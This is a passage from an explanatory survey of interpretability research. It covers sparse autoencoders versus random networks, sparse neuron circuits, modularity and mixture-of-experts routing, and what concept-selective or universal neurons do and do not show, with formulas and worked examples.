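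Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text already has the right structure, because each word or concept is absent most of the time, and random layers preserve this. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly inactive concepts and D contains their directions, a layer of random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The concepts are the same and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. The other explanation is that random layers themselves make activations sparser. In simulations, the researchers found some support for both.

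However, the features from random networks were simpler. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to the token "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain, which helps to account for their high scores.

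Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported interpretability scores that distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap's group replies that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are, so random weights have less existing structure to preserve. They leave open whether autoencoders find anything beyond what random networks contain, but argue that average scores cannot prove it.

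The bridge feature's links across languages and between text and images almost certainly come from training, although nobody has reported running the test on an untrained copy of Claude. The Chinese and Greek names of the bridge share no tokens, so a random network would be unlikely to give them a common direction, and even less likely to give a photograph the same one.

### Sparse circuits made of single units

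Newer work questions whether researchers need autoencoders at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, the parts of a model that together perform a task, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb form, as in "The athlete that the managers … (like)". They ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. They measured success by faithfulness:

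F = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. The subscripts refer to three versions of the model, one with only the circuit working normally, one with every part averaged out, and one intact. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. A circuit of about 200 units had an F close to 1, and averaging out those units removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

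Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, partly because of where researchers measured the units. A feed-forward layer computes its units' activations and then mixes them into an output. Researchers had often used the values after mixing, and circuits made of these were about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by using the activations before mixing, together with a more accurate attribution method.

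They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 units. The researchers chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single unit in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

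A circuit can be small even if its units don't each stand for one concept. One unit in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". A few hundred such units can be enough for one task while each also helps with others, as superposition would predict. Small circuits are therefore compatible with the finding that 82% of Claude features have no closely matching unit, because that finding comes from correlating features with single units, while the circuit study tests whether a small group of units can do a task.

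The circuit test also avoids the problem that Heap and colleagues found. An untrained model is no more likely to produce the right verb form than the wrong one, so no set of its units could pass. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task with short, formulaic sentences. Arora and colleagues also say that comprehensive circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary compare it with the model's own units.

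## Divided wiring, from ordinary networks to mixture-of-experts models

Researchers identified the circuits for verb forms and state capitals by picking out groups of units according to their effect on an answer. Other researchers start from the wiring. They look for structural modules in a trained network, or they build a network from separate parts and see what each part does. The experiments range from ordinary networks, where every unit in a layer can connect to every unit in the next, to mixture-of-experts models, whose parts are separate by design.

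### Clusters in ordinary networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules by turning image classifiers into graphs. Each unit becomes a point, and each connection becomes a line whose strength is the absolute value of the weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering, which *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already applied to neural networks, divides the points into k groups X₁ to X_k. It aims for a low value of

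n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strength of all lines at each unit in the group. Dividing n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group.

In a four-unit network, units A and C feed units B and D. The weights are 5 from A to B and from C to D, and 1 from A to D and from C to B. If the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, the connections between them have a total weight of 2 and each group has a volume of 12, so n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33. If A instead has both connections of weight 5 and C has both of weight 1, no division into two groups has an n-cut below 1.09, although the four weights are the same.

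For this reason, Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies in which they shuffled the weights within each layer. A few large weights among many small ones can produce clusters by themselves, and the shuffled copies show how much of the clustering comes from that. These are their results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, divided into ten groups. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and MNIST handwritten digits. Dropout means switching off random units during training.

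| Training | Connection strength leaving a group | The same, in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71% | 74% |
| MNIST, with dropout | 67% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 73% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with dropout | 65% | 73% |

The researchers trained ten networks of each kind and pruned them, removing the weakest 90% of their weights. Of the 40 networks, 39 had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffled copies. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but the division is slight, since about two thirds of the connection strength still leads out of the groups. Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized classifier trained without pruning was no more clusterable than before training.

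The training data have some influence on the clusters. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one dataset, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task rewards a network for processing the two halves separately. Networks trained on it were more clusterable than those trained on the first task when each was measured relative to its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

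Clusters of weights may not have separate functions. To test whether they do, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed clusters one layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size. In most of the networks, unusually many clusters were important, but the effect of removing a typical cluster varied between networks. It did about 50% more damage than removing a random group in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, but only half as much in a similar network trained on small pictures.

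The damage was also not specific to particular classes. In VGG-16 it was spread more evenly across classes than the damage from random groups. Still, Hod and colleagues could usually construct a single picture that activated the units in a cluster together more strongly than it would a random group. So the clusters may collect detectors for related visual features, but they do not meet the test for a functional module.

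### Locating functions by masking weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by searching for the weights that a given function needs, rather than for clusters of units. They argued that the weights do the computing, while a unit can act as just a wire that several functions use.

Their method freezes the trained weights and gives each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ that is either 1 or 0:

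w′ᵢ = wᵢ · bᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 with probability σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Training now changes only the numbers lᵢ. It minimises the loss on one function, such as addition, plus a penalty α · Σᵢ lᵢ that pushes every switch towards 0. A weight stays on only if keeping it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The weights with σ(lᵢ) above 0.5 after training form the mask for that function.

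In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal, using the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the two masks could have overlapped by at most 26% (1/3.8), even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used. When a feed-forward network with only its addition weights received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers instead.

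Another network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. It could have used one adder for both. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each sum, then removed the weights in that mask and tested the rest of the network. All sums were modulo 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
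|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, shows an almost perfect double dissociation, but its two modules both perform addition. The network learned addition twice even when the researchers presented the sums one after the other, so that one module could have computed both.

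Masks need some caution, because a search over switches can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. The table shows the results of ordinary ablation, or what the trained network can still do after the selected weights are removed, so it does not depend on a subnetwork performing well by itself.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends mostly on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they are similar. This fits the finding by Driscoll's group that many tasks in recurrent networks used the same ring of fixed points, since those tasks also shared input and output units. The proposed reason is that reuse requires routing. To reuse the a + b adder for c + d, the network would have to carry c and d to it in exactly the code used for a and b, and then carry the result somewhere else. In an ordinary network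 the same weights carry and transform information, and gradient descent seems to learn a second adder more easily than this routing.

When the researchers trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, the tasks shared few weights until a layer ran out of free ones and had to reuse some. In image classifiers with plenty of capacity, they found weights that served only one class. When they removed the weights for airplanes, the network classified many airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

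### Two halves with few connections between them

Csordás's networks divided functions even though their builders had not divided the wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether dividing the wiring also divides the functions. Their network has two halves of 100 recurrent units each, and each half receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network must output one half's digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the other half's digit otherwise. Each half can therefore specialise in its own digit, and needs to send the other half only whether that digit is odd or even.

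The researchers varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network may use. Training can move these connections around but not add to them. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the number of connections inside the halves with the number expected by chance, and here it comes to

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 for a fully connected network and ½ for two separate ones.

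Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways:

- They passed each half's activity through a bottleneck of five units, then retrained only the final readout to name either that half's own digit or the other one. The bottleneck matters because the full activity of 100 units contains so much of the original picture that a readout could succeed even on random weights.
- They trained masks that kept 5% of the weights and could name one digit, and counted how many of those weights lay in each half.
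- They compared a half's activity on pairs of trials in which one digit was the same and the other varied. In a specialised half, activity should stay similar whenever its own digit stays the same.

Each method gives a number M_own for a half's own digit and M_other for the other digit. The specialisation score is

(M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)

A half whose bottleneck allowed 90% accuracy on its own digit and 10% on the other would score 0.8. If those accuracies were 90% and 60%, it would score 0.2.

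| Connections each way | p | Q | Functional specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | lowest |
| about 1,760 | 17.6% | 0.35 | little or none |
| about 1,100 | 11% | 0.40 | mask score begins to rise substantially |
| 100 | 1% | 0.49 | the other two scores begin to rise |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.4999 | highest |

A network can therefore have very modular wiring but hardly any modularity in its functions. Each half needs to send only one bit to do the task, but the objective does not penalise sending more, and a hundred connections can carry a lot of information about a digit. The thresholds come from one small network and one task. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) cite later work by Béna and Goodman for the claim that specialisation also depends on architecture and resource limits.

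Ordinary networks seem far less divided than these networks with two halves. When p is 1%, about 1% of all connections between hidden units cross from one half to the other, and when p is 11%, about 10% do. In the pruned networks that Filan and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the connection strength crossed between groups. The measures differ, since the first counts connections between two halves and the second adds up weights between ten groups, but the gap is so wide that clusters of weights in ordinary networks are poor evidence of separate functions.

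### Penalties on connections

Builders can also let training decide where to divide the wiring and only make connections costly. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023, gives every unit a position in space and adds a cost for the length of its connections. In its simplest form, the objective becomes

loss on the task + λ · Σ |wᵢⱼ| · dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing connection, each with a weight of 2. If both connections have length 3, the unit costs 12λ, and if both have length 1, it costs 4λ. An ordinary penalty on the size of weights would cost the same in either place, so it gives units no reason to gather near the others they work with. The length cost does. If two parts of a task have nothing to do with each other, connections between them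 cost something and contribute nothing, and training tends to remove them.

Filan and colleagues encouraged clusters directly by penalising a quantity that is small when a network divides easily into groups. In small pruned networks, this lowered n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new pictures fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. In unpruned networks, the penalty lowered n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but copies with shuffled weights averaged lower still, at 8.14. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in the unpruned networks without arranging them into better clusters than chance would.

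A lower n-cut does not guarantee that functions separate. Rossigneux and Haroun report that a more recent penalty of this kind produced clear modules in the wiring, but these did not reliably specialise more than groups in ordinary networks. They trained such a network themselves on photographs of 100 classes, with four groups of units in one layer. They measured how much information the most active group gave about a picture's class, using mutual information, which ranges from 0 for no information to a maximum of 1.39 with four groups. The clustered network scored 0.049 and an ordinary one 0.036.

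OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) are language models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit therefore has few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are smaller and easier to follow than in an ordinary model. But a small circuit is a functional module only if removing it leaves performance on other tasks largely intact.

### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts model has both separate parts and the routing that Csordás and colleagues found missing in ordinary networks. In a language model, the experts usually replace the feed-forward part of a layer. Each expert is a small network with its own weights. For every token, a router takes the token's current activations x, computes a score for each expert, and turns the scores into probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the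 layer's output is

y = Σᵢ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the output is 0.5 · E₁(x) + 0.3 · E₂(x), and the other two experts do no work.

Since training improves only the experts that a token reaches, an expert with a slight head start can improve faster, attract more tokens and leave the others idle. Builders counter this with a load-balancing term in the objective:

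n · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is its average probability. With four experts and one choice per token, the term is 1 if all experts get equal use and 4 if a single expert gets everything. It says nothing about which tokens should go where.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether such systems find the right division when there is one to find. Their data follow between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label c that states the rule, and the answer is

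y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

with different constants for each rule. The researchers trained about 20,000 models, giving the modular ones exactly as many modules as there were rules. Some were a single undivided network. Some had modules and a learned way of combining them, based either on the whole input or only on the rule label. In the last kind, the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand.

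The hand-assigned models did best in most comparisons, especially with many rules. Models that learned the assignment from the whole input only slightly outperformed the undivided networks. Some of their modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the routing only the rule label reduced the problem somewhat but did not solve it.

A likely reason is that the task never required specialisation. Every module also received the rule label, so one module could learn several rules, and the loss depended only on the combined answer. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as one remedy. It would prevent idle modules, but each module could still handle some of every rule.

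### Topics or surface tokens

Experts in standard language models tend to specialise by the surface form of tokens. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) cite several earlier studies with this result and report it again for their own standard model. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts that the router favoured. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Tokens from one document were scattered over many groups, so a medical article and a film review used largely the same experts.

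The researchers then trained a second model, EMO, with the same architecture and data but one additional rule: all tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts. The router first averages each expert's probability over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. Suppose a document contains three tokens and the pool has room for two of four experts:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
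|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| kidney | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dialysis | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In a standard model that picks one expert per token, "the" would go to expert 4, which could become a specialist in articles. Here it has to go to expert 2. Since no expert can receive every "the" from every document, experts benefit from specialising in things that set documents apart.

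Load balancing can work against this rule, because balancing over only a few documents at a time pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced expert use over a much larger batch, so that different documents could use different experts. They also drew a new pool size for each document, from 8 experts up to all 127 that the router could choose, because a model trained with one pool size did worse at others.

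Grouping EMO's tokens in the same way produced topics such as health, American politics, and reviews of films and books, although nobody had labelled the documents by topic. To test whether the experts for a topic could work without the others, the researchers ranked the experts using a few sample questions from a subject and kept only the highest-ranked ones. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

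| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all experts | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, all experts | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, all experts | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Nine multiple-choice tests, all experts | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, all experts | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Points lost with a quarter of the experts | about 10 | about 1 |
| Points lost with an eighth of the experts | about 15 | about 3 |

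Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model when all experts are available, although it scores slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests. But EMO can keep most of its performance on a subject when it uses only the experts for that subject.

Some of this robustness could come from practice, because EMO trained with small pools of experts while the standard model always had every expert. Practice cannot explain all of it, because accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing when the researchers kept random experts instead of the relevant ones. On miscellaneous questions, which belong to no single subject, EMO's small subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch, which also suggests that its experts specialise.

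These experiments show that a subject's experts are nearly sufficient for the model to handle that subject. They leave open whether those experts are necessary, and whether the model could still handle other subjects without them. Demonstrating a double dissociation would require removing the mathematics experts and testing the model on history, then removing the history experts and testing it on mathematics.

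### Competition without separate wiring

Rossigneux and Haroun obtained specialised groups in a layer of an image classifier without restricting its weights or adding a router. They divided the layer's 512 units into four groups. For each picture, the group with the strongest activity stays on, and the procedure sets the others to zero. The objective has two extra terms besides the loss for classification. With qₖ(x) as the share of activity that falls to group k on picture x, they are

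average over pictures of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x) over pictures)

where H is again the entropy, here of the groups' shares. Training lowers the first term by making one group win clearly on each picture, and the second by letting different groups win on different pictures.

The mutual information between the winning group and a picture's class was then 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Accuracy hardly changed (57.8% against 58.8%). Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. These divisions correspond more to topics than to surface details, though the classification loss used class labels, unlike the two extra terms.

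The removal test is less convincing. The researchers assigned each class to the group that won most often on its pictures, removed that group, and measured the points of accuracy lost:

| Layer and training | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Second layer, clustered weights | 37.4 | 15.5 |
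| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Third layer, clustered weights | 24.5 | 10.6 |

In the second layer, the gap between a group's own classes and the others is about 11 points with competition and almost the same without it. Part of the gap follows from how the researchers assigned the classes, because removing the most active quarter of a layer should hurt more than removing another quarter, whatever its function. The network with clustered weights has an even larger gap in this layer, although most of its classes belonged to only two or three groups. Competition makes a clear difference in the third layer, where the loss on a group's own classes is three times the loss on the others, compared with one and a half times in the ordinary network.

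### Slots, pressure and contents

Each of these networks had built-in divisions, such as two halves, four groups of units or 128 experts, but no part was assigned a topic. The divisions alone did little to make the parts specialize. Béna and Goodman's halves stayed entangled until hardly any connections were left between them, and Mittal's modules did not specialize by rule even when there were exactly the right number of them. The pressure during training mattered more. EMO and the standard model had the same experts and the same documents, but EMO's experts specialized by topic and the standard model's by kind of word.

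Starting weights can also divide a network into groups. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, then strengthened the connections between units with the same tag and weakened the rest. This made simple feed-forward networks more clusterable after training, with no loss of accuracy. The effect was much weaker in convolutional networks.

The data determine what each group contains, and Rossigneux and Haroun's separate training runs give some idea of how consistently. Two classes that shared a group in a run with four groups also shared one in an independent run with eight groups 28% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The figure would have been about 48% if the eight groups had split each of the four in half. So similar pictures tend to end up together whatever the starting weights, but much of the division still varies from run to run.

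The corresponding experiment for language models would keep EMO's rule but change the documents. One could cut the training texts into paragraphs and reassemble them at random, so that each document mixed medicine, film reviews and politics. The experts, router and sentences would stay the same, but a shared pool would no longer be tied to one topic. If EMO's experts specialise by topic because of how people organise documents, that specialisation should largely disappear.

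## What a concept-selective unit does and does not tell an interpreter

EMO's builders knew how many experts it had before training began. An ordinary network isn't divided into experts in advance, so researchers often start from a single unit that responds most strongly to examples sharing a concept. Conclusions from that unit about the training data, the unit's meaning, its importance and the contents of other networks each need their own evidence.

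### From a unit to the training data

A unit dedicated to a concept is fairly good evidence that the concept was in the training data and helped with the training objective. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. No label marked airplanes, but five of the classes were airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways. One unit in the last convolutional layer came to respond to airplanes. A threshold on that unit's activation alone distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

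Units can also reveal data that the researchers did not know about. Goh and colleagues generated a picture to activate CLIP's unit for South Africa, and the picture contained the word "Imbewu", which they then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

A concept-selective unit need not be useful to the finished network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity matters for learning in the first few passes through the data, so some selective units may have been useful mainly during that period. Weakly selective units can also arise by chance, as face-selective units did in untrained networks.

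A missing unit is much weaker evidence about what a network can represent. CLIP recognised San Francisco without a unit for it. Only three of CLIP's units for places, about 4%, are for parts of Africa, which has roughly 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. This probably reflects a bias in the captions, but Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that CLIP cannot represent individual African countries, since combinations of units could do so. Even when a network has a unit for a concept, it may not depend on that unit. Bau and colleagues found a unit for windows in a network that generates pictures of kitchens, but the network drew windows in some pictures while that unit was inactive.

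### From the strongest examples to a label

CLIP's East Africa unit shows that the images that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading about what it responds to. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for this unit without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other things associated with countries, such as maps and television networks. At moderate activations, the unit responded mostly to people's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, while a person's appearance is weak evidence present in every picture of people. The unit's name is also doubtful, because the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

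A unit's top examples can account for very little of its total activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million pictures show flags and each gives the unit an activation of 30, while 100,000 show a certain kind of face and each gives it 8. The top 100 examples are all flags, but flags contribute only 3,000 to the unit's total activation, while the faces contribute 800,000. Calling this a flag unit would describe under 1% of its activity.

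Automatic labels can have the same weakness. Bau and colleagues took the positions in the pictures where a unit was in the top 1% of its activations, and labelled the unit by comparing them with the areas that another program had marked as showing each of 1,825 concepts. They scored the match with the Jaccard index, and the airplane unit got 9.0%. Rare concepts get low scores on this index even when the unit detects them well. The unit's area is always 1% of all positions, so a concept that covers 0.1% of positions could score at most 10%, even if the unit's area included every example. The test on ImageNet is more convincing, because those pictures came from a different collection.

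Using a different collection matters even more for language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a unit and read the ten sentences that activated it most. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone with only one of these collections would have given the unit a clear but wrong label.

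Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set:

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one unit | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections of sentences. Random directions looked just as meaningful as units, so a pattern was no evidence that a unit was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain both results by the geometry of BERT's embeddings. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction will resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest out in a given direction differs from one collection to the next.

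It is unclear how far this illusion extends to other units. The 768 numbers are BERT's output, and no activation function acts on each one separately, so there is little reason for concepts to line up with individual numbers. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues had the impression that single units were easier to interpret than random directions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, because their effect should be the same in any context. The prompts that most strongly activated these units came from at least two kinds of text, but the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit's strongest activations all came from one kind.

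Descriptions written by a language model need the same checks. Heap and colleagues could not reliably use their scores to distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Such a score would also fail to reveal the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found if the scoring passages came from the same kind of text as the passages used to write the description. A stricter test would use several text collections and include passages that activate the unit only moderately.

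### From selectivity to importance

Even a unit with the right label may matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the class selectivity of units in image classifiers as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds only to one class scores 1. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and measured the loss over all test pictures. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that came from the early layers, and in later layers there was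 no relationship.

Duplicate units may have hidden some of the damage. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another study in which selectivity looked mildly beneficial once the researchers removed many units together. But no ablation can show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective to

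loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs, a penalty that lowered selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. When selectivity was lowered to 0.12, accuracy returned to its level without the penalty, and it fell further when selectivity dropped below 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

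The network might have kept its selectivity but moved it to directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers these also became less selective, so the penalty did not just move selectivity from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. Those layers may therefore still have had directions for single classes, even though their individual units were no longer selective.

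Other ablations seem to contradict this. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. When every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall loss is the average of the losses d_c on the C classes:

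overall loss = (1/C) · Σ d_c

In a network with 365 classes, removing a unit that lowers accuracy on one class by 36.5 points and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, while removing a unit that lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points lowers it by 0.2. Judged by overall accuracy, the second unit looks twice as important, although only the first has a specific function. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their networks, where removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

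Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Removing random directions instead of units did less damage to the worst class. They also trained a classifier to use a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would suffer most when the unit was removed, and tested it on networks with other random seeds. It was right for 38% of units, compared with well under 1% for guessing. Selectivity is therefore useful for predicting what a unit does, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

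Specific damage still does not make a set of units a module for one class. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of a layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units and tested the network on new pictures:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Right scene out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
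| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are nearly sufficient for recognizing ski resorts and, in this network, apparently necessary. They also matter to other classes. The average loss in the last column is 0.7 points, which adds up to about 255 points over 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so the other classes must have lost at least 150 between them. This makes sense if the network also uses snow and trees to recognize other scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important for many classes.

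Selectivity for a class is a poor measure of selectivity for a concept. A unit that responds only to snow may have low class selectivity because snow appears in ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for such features. Their results and those of Leavitt and Morcos are a good reason to distrust selectivity as a measure of importance, but they don't show that a unit like CLIP's neuron 244 is unimportant.

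### From one network to another

An interpreter who has worked out what a unit does would like to find it again in the next model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under favourable conditions, with five language models that had the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and compared each unit i in one model with every unit in the other four. Their measure was the excess correlation,

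eᵢ = average over the other models of [ max ρ(i, unit) − max ρ(i, random direction) ]

where ρ is the correlation between two activations over all the tokens. The second term is a baseline that shows how good a match the same search would find if units were no better than arbitrary directions.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in a small Pythia model (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). Units that recurred were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of units that each detect a single thing, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. One made the model less likely to predict a year.

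The percentage depends on the cut-off, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled value. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. With the same cut-off of 0.5, the share of recurring units rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. At 300,000 steps, the share would be 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. Over 80% of the units that recurred at one checkpoint still recurred at the next.

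Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the recurring units changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other units changed them very little. If this holds, a model can lose about 94% of its feed-forward units with little effect, which is surprising enough to need replication. The first layer accounted for a disproportionate share of the damage. The measure covers predictions in general, so it shows that recurring units matter but not that any of them has a specific function.

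A low rate of recurrence doesn't mean that the models learned different concepts. Suppose that one model gives a concept a its own unit, while another spreads a and three unrelated concepts evenly over four units, the first of which is

h = (a + b + c + d)/2

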